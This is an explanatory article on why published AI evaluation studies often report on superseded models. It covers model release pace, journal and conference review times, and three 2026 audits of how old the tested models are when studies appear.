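# How AI findings go out of date during journal review

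## How can an AI finding be out of date on the day it is published?

Most published AI research rests on tests of particular models, which companies replace every few months. Writing up a study and getting it through a scientific journal also takes months, so the model may already have one or more successors when the paper is published. Whether that makes the finding out of date depends on the paper's exact conclusion.

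On 13 July 2026, only three days after accepting it, *Scientific Reports* published a study by Güçlü, Yelbay and Karadağ that tested four AI models on the Turkish specialization exam for dentists. But the newest of the four models was already about 287 days old by then, according to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), an audit of 40 hand-picked AI studies. Under Iacono's coding rule, this figure, called model age at publication, is the number of days from the public release of the newest model in a study to the study's publication.

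The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the American company Anthropic, was released on 29 September 2025, 287 days before 13 July. The study also tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The 287-day figure is slightly uncertain because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, dates DeepSeek-V3.2 to 1 December 2025, which would make the newest model 224 days old on 13 July. Either way, all four models had successors by the time the paper was available. OpenAI had followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, and it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the day before the journal accepted the paper.

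The paper was published only three days after acceptance, so nearly all of the 287 days passed earlier, while the authors planned, tested and wrote and while the journal had the manuscript. Iacono's entry for the paper doesn't give dates for the tests or the submission, so the case doesn't prove that journal review is slow.

### What exactly the authors tested

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and replies with text, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the program on enormous amounts of writing. Developers usually sell newly trained versions under related names. Models with related names, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, make up a model family.

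One model name can cover more than one version. OpenAI released GPT-4o in several fixed, dated versions called snapshots, including those of 6 August 2024 and 20 November 2024. A researcher who records the snapshot tells others exactly which version to run to repeat the test. "ChatGPT", however, is the name of an app, and OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing what users see at the top of the screen. Someone who types exam questions into the app and writes down only "ChatGPT" has no record of which model answered.

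Even a full model name doesn't always show exactly what was tested. Anthropic sends some requests for its model Claude Fable 5 to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, when they trigger a safeguard. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that this happened on 2% of the tasks in its test of professional work, and Anthropic puts the average at under 5% of sessions. A model's name also doesn't specify its settings. Epoch AI's table of models has separate rows for Claude Opus 4.6 answering straight away and for the same model with different allowances of "thinking", the text a model may write before its final answer.

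The tests are often simple. In *Comparative Performance of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5...*, Keser, Celen and Namdar Pekiner (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same Turkish dental exam. They used 132 radiology questions from a public question bank, 126 on theory and six with images. Each question had five options and one right answer, and all four models received identical prompts (the text that a user sends to a model). A model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. Researchers call a fixed set of questions or tasks a benchmark if they use it to compare many models.

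An AI test score applies to a particular model, set of questions, way of asking and date. Chance also affects the score, because most models pick their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time. In *Accuracy of large language models in the Turkish dental specialization examination (DUS)*, Karaaslan, Yilan and Tirimoğulları (2026) asked seven consumer AI products 1,027 questions from this exam, each question once. To compare a later model with those results, a researcher would need to know which models the seven products used during the test, and would still have to allow for some variation between runs.

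### From a test to a published paper

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before journal review, or without it. It can appear within days of being finished, but readers have no guarantee that an outside specialist has checked it.

The other route is through a journal, and many authors take both. An editor reads the manuscript and either rejects it or sends it to referees, specialists in the subject who usually review alongside their regular jobs. They report on the methods and on whether the results support the conclusions. The authors reply and revise, occasionally with new experiments, and the referees may look again. If the editor then accepts the paper, the journal prepares the text and publishes it. The time from submission to publication is the publication delay. Model age at publication is counted from the day a developer releases the model, possibly long before the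 authors have thought of their study.

Papers can change between preprint and journal publication. The dental study by Karaaslan and colleagues seems to have begun as a preprint, *Accuracy of Large Language Models in the Dental Specialization Examination*, which has almost the same title and an identically worded aim. The preprint includes 1,427 questions. The journal version includes 1,027, after dropping 13 that the examiners had officially cancelled from an initial 1,040. Someone who reads the study early may therefore see different numbers from someone who waits for the checked version.

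Skipping journal review doesn't guarantee a current model either. *BackendForge*, a preprint presenting a benchmark for programming tasks, appeared on 13 July 2026, the same day as the dental study by Güçlü and colleagues. The strongest model in *BackendForge* was GPT-5.5, which was about 80 days old and much newer than any model in the dental study. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 four days before the preprint appeared.

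### How fast the best model changes

The pace of AI model releases has changed considerably since 2023, and Epoch AI has measured it by identifying which model led its capabilities index on each day. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number meant to capture general ability across tasks. Epoch AI gives more weight to more informative benchmarks and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them.

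GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, led the index for 352 days. A team that tested it in its first week had almost a year to publish before another model took the lead. Claude 3 Opus overtook it at the end of February 2024, and from then through June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of the models that followed GPT-4, at 98 days. Seven weeks is little time to run a study, let alone have it reviewed. If a team tests the leading model on its release day and publishes two months later, there is a somewhat better than even chance that another model has taken the lead.

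The seven-week figure probably overstates the turnover a little, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the top estimated score as a change of leader, however small. GPT-5, for example, lost first place in October 2025 to GPT-5 Pro, whose score was half a point higher, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate. If only statistically significant changes counted, several of the leads would be moderately longer. The ranking also uses today's estimates of past models' scores, which shift slightly as new results come in.

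The index helps show how far a tested model has fallen behind, though only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. At the end of June 2026 the top model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored about 161, some 11 points above GPT-5, the strongest of the four models in the study by Güçlü and colleagues. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 11 points equal nine to ten months of progress at that rate. Score differences can also be compared with changes in the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of that horizon.

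A paper may report on an old model even though its authors chose well when they ran their tests. GPT-5 led the index until 7 October 2025. If Güçlü and colleagues had tested it in the first days of that month, their frontier gap (the distance between the model they tested and the best one available at the time) would have been zero. The lead then changed at least six times before their paper appeared. By contrast, a team that tests a weak or old model when better ones are available starts with a gap that no editor could have prevented.

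An 11-point difference on the index is only limited evidence about how models perform in dentistry. The index can underrate models that specialise in one field and overrate models whose developers have tuned them to do well on benchmarks. A large gain in general ability might also leave an exam score almost unchanged if the older models already got most of the questions right. Someone has to run the exam again on a newer model to find out how much the score has changed.

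### Three things that "obsolete" can mean

People who call an AI study obsolete may mean that the model it tested has a successor, that nobody outside the company that made the model can run it any more, or that the study's conclusion no longer holds. One of these can be true without the others, and much of the argument about slow journals depends on which one the speaker means.

A model is superseded when its developer has publicly released a newer model in the same family. All four models in the dental study had been superseded by the day it was published. A reader can infer very little about the study from this alone, because many people keep using superseded models, and a hospital or school that has built a service around one may keep it for years.

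A model is withdrawn when its developer stops offering it and outsiders can no longer run it. Withdrawal also prevents them from checking the original result. Whether this can happen depends on how the developer distributed the model. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3.2, so anyone who keeps a copy can run it whatever the company does next. Outsiders can reach GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only through services that their developers control. A model can become unavailable even while it is still the newest of its kind. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but access was then interrupted until the company restored it on 1 July.

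The most serious way a finding can be out of date is that its conclusion no longer holds, which can happen with or without the other two. Suppose a team reports that no AI model can solve a certain kind of problem. A rival company's release can make that statement false while the model the team tested is still the latest in its family and still on sale. A conclusion can also remain true after newer models have replaced the one tested. *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, published in *Scientific Reports* in October 2025, has the highest model age in Iacono's audit, at about 939 days. The newest model in the study was GPT-4. If the experiment was sound, its result is as true of GPT-4 now as it was when the experiment was run.

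Much of the difference lies in grammar. Take two sentences, adapted from an illustration of Iacono's:

- "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, scored 68%."
- "Language models score 68%."

The same experiment can be reported in two ways. A sentence that describes how the tested models performed on a task stays true whatever companies release later. A sentence that says language models cannot do the task covers every current model, including those released after testing ended. If newer models score 90% on the task, the second sentence is wrong on the day the journal prints it, even if the experiment was done correctly. A flawed experiment is a separate problem that would undermine both sentences.

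Conclusions of the second kind are class-level claims, which are about "AI" or "language models" in general but rest on tests of particular models. A conclusion's claim currency is how far it is still supported after the models and products have changed. This varies a good deal. Rankings and statements about what AI cannot do are likely to lose currency sooner than findings about how people work with AI. Authors have some control over it. Keser and colleagues named all four of their models in their paper's title, whereas Güçlü and colleagues wrote of the "performance of large language models", so someone who reads only their title cannot tell which models they tested.

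Many papers refer to "language models" in general, and the models in that class keep changing. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2025) searched 7,650 papers from ten major language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2023 for the phrase "language model" and the names of specific models. At one conference in 2020, Google's BERT and its derivatives made up 55% of mentions of named models. By 2023 their share there had fallen to 25%, and the GPT family had passed them with 30%. Between conferences three years apart, the mix of models overlapped by only 24% to 31%. Over the same period, the general phrase appeared much more often per paper, but papers didn't name more models. Around 80% of the papers mentioned one family more often than all the others combined, so "language models" in those papers mostly meant that family as it stood at the time of writing.

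## How long does journal review take, and where do the months go?

A paper published in *Science* typically spends about eight months at the journal. Biomedical journals as a whole are faster, typically accepting a paper three to four months after it arrives. Some papers take a year or more, but they are the exception at most journals with public data on review times. Such long waits are more common when counted from the first submission to any journal, because a rejected paper has to start again at the next one.

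### The first decision

*Science* adds a step to the editor's first reading. Its editors reject some papers at once and send the others to the Board of Reviewing Editors, several hundred outside experts who quickly score each paper and suggest referees. Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026) analysed the journal's records in *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, and Science and Humanity Lab's *Five years of submissions to Science and Science Advances* follows the papers from stage to stage. *Science* received 68,047 manuscripts between 2015 and 2019. Editors rejected 20,755 straight away and another 35,447 after hearing from the board. The remaining 11,845 went to referees, and the journal accepted 4,181, or 6% of all submissions.

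This stage is fast. The median time to a first decision at *Science* was eight days in 2025, according to Manusights, a company that publishes guides to journals for authors. Manusights gives the same figure for *Nature*. Individual papers can wait longer. On SciRev, a website where authors describe their experiences with journals, one author reported that a paper rejected by *Science* in 2021 took two days to reach a board member, then spent 11 days with that person and another 13 back with the editors.

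The eight-day figure is a poor guide for authors whose papers get published. More than four in five submissions to *Science* never reached a referee in those years, so the median mostly reflects quick rejections. The American Geophysical Union reports times for its journals both with and without manuscripts that never reached a referee. At *AGU Advances*, the median time to a first decision in the third quarter of 2026 was eight days for all manuscripts, but 72.5 days for those that went to referees. An analysis of health-policy journals presented at the Peer Review Congress found that many journals don't say which of the two figures they report.

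### Referees, revision and new experiments

When *Science* sends a paper for outside review, it uses at least two referees and usually asks for their reports within two weeks. A *Nature* referee also takes about two weeks after agreeing to review. But the median time to a first decision after outside review is 64 days at *Science*, by Manusights' account of the journal's 2025 figures, and about two months at *Nature*, based on 90 reports that authors chose to post on SciRev. The remaining time includes the editor's search for willing referees, delays from late reports and the time editors need to weigh the reports.

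Authors then revise the paper, which takes most of the remaining time. At *Science* in 2025, the median time to a first decision after review was 64 days, and the median time to acceptance was 184 days. The 120-day gap isn't an exact measure of revision time, because the 64-day median includes papers that the journal later rejected, but it shows that the period after the first reports is longer than the wait for them.

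Editors, referees and authors all have some control over how long review takes. Referees propose changes, but an editor decides which changes the authors must make. In Times Higher Education's *Harnessing the power of Nature*, a *Nature* editor said his staff sometimes overruled all three referees on whether to publish a paper or whether it needed another experiment. The authors decide how quickly to do the work. Adding a paragraph might take an afternoon, while running a new experiment with human participants might take months.

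*Publishing Without Journals* (2026), which argues for replacing journals with an open archive, calls much of the delay "pure overhead". That seems fair for the search for referees and the production queue, but less so for revision. In *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the published correspondence between referees and authors at *Nature Communications* from 2017 to 2024. Referees were most demanding in the first round and focused more on a paper's core claims than on its presentation. Some of the revision time therefore goes into testing claims that readers will rely on, although the correspondence can't show whether each requested change was worth the wait.

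Revised papers often go back to the referees. The SciRev reports for *Nature* average 1.6 rounds of review. One SciRev contributor described a process that took almost a year, in which the journal added new referees in later rounds. New referees can raise objections that nobody made in the first round.

Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Which Review Aspect Has a Greater Impact on the Duration*, compared the tone of referees' comments at *Nature Communications* with the time from submission to acceptance, and found that more negative comments were only weakly associated with longer reviews. They also cite Liang and colleagues, who analyzed 778,345 papers and found that more novel ones tend to take longer. If this holds for AI research, the papers that journals most want may also take the longest.

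### From acceptance to publication

After acceptance, the journal edits and typesets the paper, and the authors check the proofs. *Science* took a median of 62 days to get from acceptance to online publication in 2025. Other journals are often quicker. The Royal Society's *Publishing times* gives medians of 32 to 70 days for six of the society's journals.

Early-release formats shorten this stage. *Science* puts selected papers online ahead of the issue under the name First Release, and *Nature* has posted some accepted manuscripts before editing them. *Nature*'s publisher, Springer Nature, also has a format called Article in Press for its fully open-access journals. It posts an unedited version one to two weeks after the authors finish their proofs and sign the licence. The text may still contain errors and can change before the final version replaces it.

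None of these formats shortens the time before acceptance. If *Science* published every paper on the day of acceptance, the typical total would fall by about a quarter, from about 246 days to 184. (The 246 is approximate because it is the sum of two medians.) Early release could have saved the Turkish dental study three days at most.

### Does review often take a year or more?

*Nature*'s sister journals give some idea of how long acceptance can take at selective journals. Journal Metrics, a small website that calculates review times from the dates in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, covers *Nature Communications* and *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Some publishers and journals also release their own figures. These include PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, and *HKS Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal that tries to publish papers within one to three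 months of their entering review and reports its figures in *About our Numbers*. All the figures below cover only the journal that published the paper and leave out any time lost at journals that had rejected it.

| Journal or publisher | Submission to acceptance | Submission to online publication |
|---|---|---|
| *Science*, 2025 (Manusights) | 184 days | about 246 days |
| *Nature Communications*, 2024–2025 (Journal Metrics) | 248 days | not given |
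| *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024–2025 (Journal Metrics) | 255 days | not given |
| Six Royal Society journals, 2025 | not given | 140 to 258 days |
| Four PLOS journals, 2025 | not given | 171 to 298 days |
| HKS Misinformation Review, 2024 | 124 days | about 156 days |

These typical times are all under a year, but slower papers can come close. At *Nature Communications*, the middle half of papers took between 177 and 338 days to be accepted, so a quarter took more than 338 days even before production. The samples are small, with 100 papers for *Nature Communications* and 36 for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which publishes a lot of AI research.

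The largest study points to much shorter reviews. Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres (2026), in *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review*, calculated the time from submission to acceptance for 7.76 million articles in 8,860 journals. They were comparing male and female authors, and the group medians ranged from 90 to 118 days. These figures also leave out earlier rejections and production time. They come from biomedicine and the life sciences, so they are a better guide for a study of chatbots in dentistry than for a paper in a computer-science journal. *Publishing Without Journals* puts computer science among the slower fields, along with mathematics and economics.

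Averages across a field can hide very slow journals. *Vet the journal before you submit* collected the dates of 29,054 papers from 39 journals in zoological medicine and related fields. Almost no paper at *Animals* took more than a year, but 44.5% did at *Chelonian Conservation and Biology*, a journal about turtles and tortoises. Someone who has published mostly in slow journals could truthfully say that review often takes a year.

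The journals' own figures don't include the time authors lose to rejection. *Reducing publication delay to improve the efficiency and impact of conservation science* separates the delay at the journal that finally publishes a paper, which averaged 186 days in its sample, from the delay at journals the authors tried before. A quick rejection by an editor takes about a week, and a rejection after review takes far longer. Suppose *Science* rejects a paper after 64 days, which isn't unusually slow for that journal, and the authors send it to *Nature Communications* the same day. If that journal takes its usual 248 days to accept it, 312 days have passed, and a few weeks of production bring the total close to a year.

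*Biomedical journal speed and efficiency* measured the longer period by asking authors when they first submitted their paper to any journal. Among the 212 who could give approximate dates, the median was five months to acceptance and seven to publication. The middle half took five to 12 months to reach publication, so about a quarter took a year or longer. This is probably the best single test of the claim, although it relied on authors' memories and covered only published papers.

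Some sources give longer times, but their figures are weak evidence. *Scientific Utopia* (2012) includes one researcher's record of 39 papers, which took a median of 564 days from first submission to print. That record is old, and it measures the time to the printed issue instead of the online version. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) gives a median of 30.5 months for authors who keep resubmitting until a journal accepts their paper, but this figure comes from a simulation with assumed acceptance rates. The Scientist reports that publication can take "up to 18 months" after submission, which is the slow end of the range.

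"Often takes a year or more" is wrong for the typical paper at a single journal. It is defensible for the total time from first submission to publication, including any earlier journals, if "often" means about one paper in four. The share may well be higher for AI studies that are first submitted to *Nature* or *Science* and then published elsewhere, but none of these figures measures that group.

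### Are journals getting slower?

Journals have received many more papers since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since then, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*, which describes a study by the journal's editors. *Science* and its sister journal *Science Advances* together received more than 50,000 papers in 2025, the University of Vermont reports. That is more than twice the two journals' combined yearly average over the roughly five years from 2015 that Zhang and colleagues studied.

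More submissions don't necessarily lead to longer reviews, because editors can reject weak papers without sending them to referees. The editors of *Organization Science* reject most of the new submissions, many at the first screening. In a rare before-and-after measurement, *Behind the Scenes at Investigative Ophthalmology & Visual Science* reports that submissions to that journal grew by 26% between 2021 and 2024, while the median time to a first decision on papers sent to referees rose from 35 days to 38. Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues also found no substantial change in review times between 2003 and 2024, although their data end too early to capture the latest growth.

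Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, say that editors find it increasingly hard to recruit willing and qualified referees. They use mathematical models to show how the shortage could keep getting worse. In the models, more submissions exhaust the supply of good referees, so reviews become less reliable. As the preprint, *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025), explains, less reliable reviews encourage more authors to try their luck at a prestigious journal, which adds to the submissions. The models describe this cycle but don't measure how far it has gone. The preprint appeared in July 2025, and the journal version followed seven months later, in February 2026.

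### Conferences and TMLR

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review papers on a fixed timetable. NeurIPS, one of the largest, closed its main 2025 call for papers on 15 May and announced its decisions on 18 September, 126 days later. ICML, another large conference, took 91 days that year, from 30 January to 1 May. Both are faster than the 184 days to acceptance at *Science*, mainly because a conference can't allow long revisions. Authors have a short period to answer the referees, and the organisers then decide on all the papers at once.

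Conferences have a smaller speed advantage over journals if the wait is measured to the event itself. NeurIPS 2025 opened on 2 December, 201 days after the submission deadline, which is only about six weeks less than the typical time to online publication at *Science*. Rejection from a conference also adds a delay, because authors must wait for the next suitable deadline.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has no submission deadlines. It gives referees about two weeks for a paper of standard length and aims to reach a decision in roughly two months. The two-month figure is a target, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians that other journals report for papers they have already handled.

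### How many new leading models does a paper miss?

The lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed 17 times in roughly 28 months, or about once every 50 days. If a team runs its last experiment 270 days before its paper is published, then at that rate the paper misses about five changes of lead (270 ÷ 50 = 5.4).

A gap of 270 days is realistic for a journal paper. Systematic reviews in medicine are a close parallel, because they gather all the existing studies on a question and go out of date when new ones appear. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011 and found a median of 8.0 months, about 243 days, between the last search for studies and publication. About five of those months came before acceptance, and that time included writing the review as well as waiting for the journal.

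With a four-month conference cycle, the same calculation gives 120 ÷ 50 = 2.4, or about two changes of lead. This assumes that the team runs its last experiment right before the deadline and that readers see the paper as soon as the organisers accept it. If readers wait until the conference itself, the paper misses about four changes, based on the NeurIPS 2025 schedule.

At the recent pace of about 14 index points a year, the best available model gains about ten points during the journal's 270 days and between four and five during the conference's 120. A team that chose the conference would still publish results from a model that was no longer the best, but that model would trail the best one by less than half as many points.

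## How old are the tested models when studies appear, and is review to blame?

The leading AI model changes about five times between a journal paper's last experiment and its publication, but that count leaves out any lag that existed when the tests were run. Many teams test models that are weaker than the best ones available at the time. Three audits from 2026 measured how weak or how old the tested models were. Their results suggest that both journal review and the authors' choice of model contribute to the lag, but the audits lack the data to show how much each contributes.

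### The gap on the day of the test

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the tested models trailed the best ones. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT". They then used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the 18,574 papers that had tested a named model and reported a numerical result. The audit focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It counted each paper once, by the strongest model it tested, so a paper that compared several models was assigned the smallest lag among them.

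A paper's frontier gap is the difference between the scores of the best model of the day and the tested model on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The top score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper tested a model roughly ten months behind the best.

About 17% of the papers had tested the leading model and so had no gap, while a quarter had a gap of about 17 points or more. The median gap was 12.63 points in education and 3.09 in scientific reasoning.

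The gap also widened by 4.07 points a year. The top score was rising about three times as fast, so researchers must have been moving to better models, but more slowly than companies released them. GPT-4 was the most common main model in every quarter from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, by which time it was nearly two and a half years old.

The weak point in this calculation is the test date, which most papers don't give. For 94% of the papers included, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. They made the same assumption for preprints, which don't have to wait for a journal. In the 746 papers that did state a test date, the median gap was just 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress.

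The figure for the 746 papers that state their test dates, 3.52, is a third of the headline figure. It is the better measurement because only it rests on real dates, but it describes a smaller and less typical group. Medical papers state their test dates far more often than coding papers do, and authors who record dates may also be more careful about which model they pick.

If a paper identifies its model only as "GPT-4", the audit treats it as a test of the first version, from March 2023, which overstates the gap if the study used a later version. Gringras and Salahshoor also lowered their estimate of how fast the gap is widening, from 5.53 points a year in the first version of the audit to 4.07 in the revision of September 2026. The direction of the result looks more reliable than its size, because the gap stays positive and keeps widening when they replace Epoch AI's index with either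 of two other model rankings.

If the test dates are roughly right, this gap exists before any referee has seen the paper.

### How old the models are at publication

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the gap in time rather than capability. They collected 11,628 PubMed records dated January 2023 to June 2026 and used fixed search patterns to find model names in the titles and abstracts. They then counted the quarters between the release of the newest model family in a record and the record's publication. They could calculate this for 5,775 records. The measure is close to model age at publication, but it dates model families rather than exact models.

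The mean age of the tested models rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. Some increase was inevitable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023 and nobody could have published a study of an old version. A model family that gets no new releases also grows a quarter older every quarter, whatever researchers do.

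Bin Tareaf and colleagues allowed for this by calculating that the mean age would have reached 10.92 quarters if medical researchers had kept the mix of model families they were using in 2023. They estimate that the move to newer models offset a little over half of the ageing.

The age of the tested models differed greatly between types of study. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to different groups, such as doctors who use an AI model and doctors who don't. The median trial in the audit had tested a model released seven quarters (21 months) earlier, while the median for preprints was one quarter.

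These averages contain some avoidable errors. The audit includes reviews and commentaries, which may name a model without having tested it. Its hand-made table of release dates also stops at the end of 2025 and is missing some earlier releases. The latest DeepSeek model in the table is R1, from early 2025. If a study from spring 2026 tested DeepSeek-V3.2, which Epoch AI dates to December 2025, the audit would treat the model as five quarters old instead of two. Missing releases make recent papers look further behind than they were, so they may explain part of the rise to 6.08.

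Iacono's audit, where the Turkish dental example comes from, is far smaller, covering 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median model age at publication was 281 days, and the middle half ranged from 75 to 478 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints.

Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety, coded them alone and wrote the paper in two days with the help of GPT-5.6. Such an audit can show that model ages of a year or more occur in many kinds of AI research, but not how common they are. A different choice of 40 studies might have given quite different medians.

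### Why nobody should average the three results

The audits used different units, but that is the smaller difficulty. They also measured different things, as the table sets out.

| | Gringras and Salahshoor | Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Iacono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Index points behind the best model at the time of the test | Quarters from the newest named family's latest release to publication | Days from the newest model's release to publication |
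| Papers behind the main figure | 12,668 | 5,775 | 40 |
| Main figure | Median of 10.45 points | Mean of 6.08 quarters in the second quarter of 2026 | Median of 281 days |
| Field | Five main subjects, plus others | Medicine | Mixed |
| Choice of papers | Keyword search | Keyword search | By hand, for variety |

A paper can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a team tests the best model on the day of its release and then waits a year for a journal to publish the study, the frontier gap is zero but the model age at publication is a year. If another team tests a small, cheap model in the week of its release and posts a preprint a few days later, the model is nearly new at publication but may be 15 points behind the best one.

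The audits can assign different dates to the same model name. If a paper from late 2025 says only "GPT-4", Gringras and Salahshoor would date the model to March 2023, while Bin Tareaf and colleagues would date it to the second quarter of 2025, when GPT-4.1 was released. A medical paper may also be in more than one of the samples, so an average across the audits could count it more than once.

Both large audits found that the lag was growing. Their agreement gives some support to the finding, because they used different measures and databases, but it doesn't show why the lag grew.

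### How much of the lag comes from review?

The first version of *Frontier Lag*, from May 2026, attributed about a quarter of the gap to the typical time from submission to publication in each field, and the rest to other causes. Gringras and Salahshoor dropped that estimate in the September revision. They now say that subtracting a typical publication delay from the median gap does not give the share due to review.

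The revision is right about this, because the frontier gap stops at the test date. It doesn't include the months that the paper later spends at a journal, so subtracting those months from it is a mistake.

The assumed test dates make the problem worse, because the gap between a paper's strongest model and the best one available depends on them. For example, the strongest model in a September 2025 paper might have been Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130. GPT-5 led the index that month with 150. If the authors ran their tests that month, the gap was 20 points. If they ran them a year earlier, the gap was smaller because the best model available then was weaker.

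Gringras and Salahshoor repeated their calculation with different guesses for all the papers that don't state a date.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median frontier gap |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |

These figures don't establish how much of the gap is due to review, because that share depends on the assumed delay between testing and publication. With an assumed delay of zero, the gap is the distance from the best model on the day of publication, 14.84 points. If the real delay was 180 days, 10.45 of those points already existed at the time of the test and the other 4.39 (30%) built up afterwards. If it was a year, 11.01 points (74%) built up afterwards. For most papers, nobody knows which delay is closer to the real one.

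Besides review, the time after the test includes analysing the results, writing the paper, and any months spent at journals that rejected it. The medians cover slightly different sets of papers, so the difference between two of them doesn't show what happened to a typical paper while it waited.

The 746 papers with stated dates had a median gap of 3.52 points, very close to the 3.83 for the whole sample when the delay is assumed to be a year. Perhaps researchers who state their dates choose better models. Or the usual delay may be much longer than 180 days, in which case most teams tested fairly good models and fell behind while writing up and waiting for journals. One way to check would be to ignore the stated dates in those 746 papers and apply the 180-day assumption instead. If the median rose from about 3.5 towards ten, the assumption would be at fault.

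For a single paper, model age at publication adds up the time from the model's release to the test, the time from the test to submission, and the publication delay. If the journal had published the paper on the day it arrived, the model would have been younger by the length of that delay.

The median publication delays at the Royal Society and PLOS journals, 140 to 298 days, are about a third to three-quarters of the 395-day median for journal articles in Iacono's audit. The two sets of figures come from different papers, so this comparison is a rough illustration, not an estimate. It shows that review and production can make up much of a model's age at publication, though they add nothing to a gap measured on the day of the test.

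Better data may not be hard to get. PubMed has submission dates for many medical papers, and researchers could match them with the release dates of the tested models, though none of the three audits did so.

In Iacono's sample, the median model was 339 days older in journal articles than in preprints, which appear without journal review. That gap is longer than the typical publication delay at any of the journals above, which suggests that the two groups differ in something besides review. For instance, authors who post preprints may work in faster-moving subjects or run simpler studies.

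Three of the preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, tested models that were already between 455 and 722 days old. Review did not contribute to this delay unless the papers had spent a long time at a journal before they were posted.

### Do trials test old models because trials are slow?

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that randomised trials look out of date because of the models their authors choose. They reject slow research as the explanation for the 21-month median, although a trial needs a plan, ethical approval and participants before testing can start.

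The audit counts a model family as active if its developer released a new version in 2024 or later, and as discontinued otherwise. People may still be able to use the existing models in a discontinued family. Of the 58 randomised trials that named a model family, 62% had tested a discontinued one, compared with 16% of preprints. GPT-3.5 accounts for much of the discontinued group. The 2,070 records that named it or ChatGPT had a median model age of eight quarters.

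They then looked only at studies of active families, and the difference in model age between trials and other studies almost disappeared. The models in these trials were 0.02 quarters older than those in other studies with original data, with a 95% confidence interval from half a quarter younger to about half a quarter older. If trials were out of date because they take so long, the difference should have remained. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the age of the models in trials comes from a choice that researchers could make differently.

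The conclusion depends heavily on how they dated the active families. They gave each family the date of its most recent release before the study's publication, whichever version the study had used. Their worked example is a randomised trial from the second quarter of 2026 that named GPT-4. Their table lists four releases in that family, from the original GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4.1 in the second quarter of 2025, so they give the trial a model age of four quarters. The correct figure would be eight quarters if the trial had used GPT-4o, and 13 if it had used the original GPT-4.

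A preprint from the same quarter that had actually tested GPT-4.1 would also get a model age of four quarters. Under this rule, as long as a developer keeps releasing new versions of a model family, all studies of that family that come out in the same quarter get the same model age, even if one team ran its tests last month and another spent two years recruiting patients. The rule alone could therefore explain the finding of no difference between types of study.

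Bin Tareaf and colleagues call the rule conservative, which is true for their main trend because it makes models look younger and the lag smaller. But in the comparison between trials and other studies, it hides the kind of difference they were looking for. They repeated the trend analysis using the earliest release of each family, but don't report doing the same for the comparison. Doing so wouldn't have helped much, since it also gives every study of a family the same release date. Checking the comparison would require looking up the model versions in the papers.

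That wouldn't take long, because only 22 trials named an active family. Half of them named GPT-4, for which the rule can be wrong by more than two years. The authors say that they could detect only a large difference with so few trials, and that the result doesn't rule out some effect of slow research.

The audit's two groups can also misclassify slow research as a poor choice of model. Suppose a team began a trial in spring 2023 with GPT-3.5, which was then only a few months old, and published it two years later. The model was old at publication because the work was slow. But OpenAI had stopped adding to the family by 2024, so the audit counts this as a trial of a discontinued family and attributes the model's age to the team's choice. Limiting the comparison to active families excludes slow trials like this one. The 62% could therefore reflect slow research as easily as poor choices.

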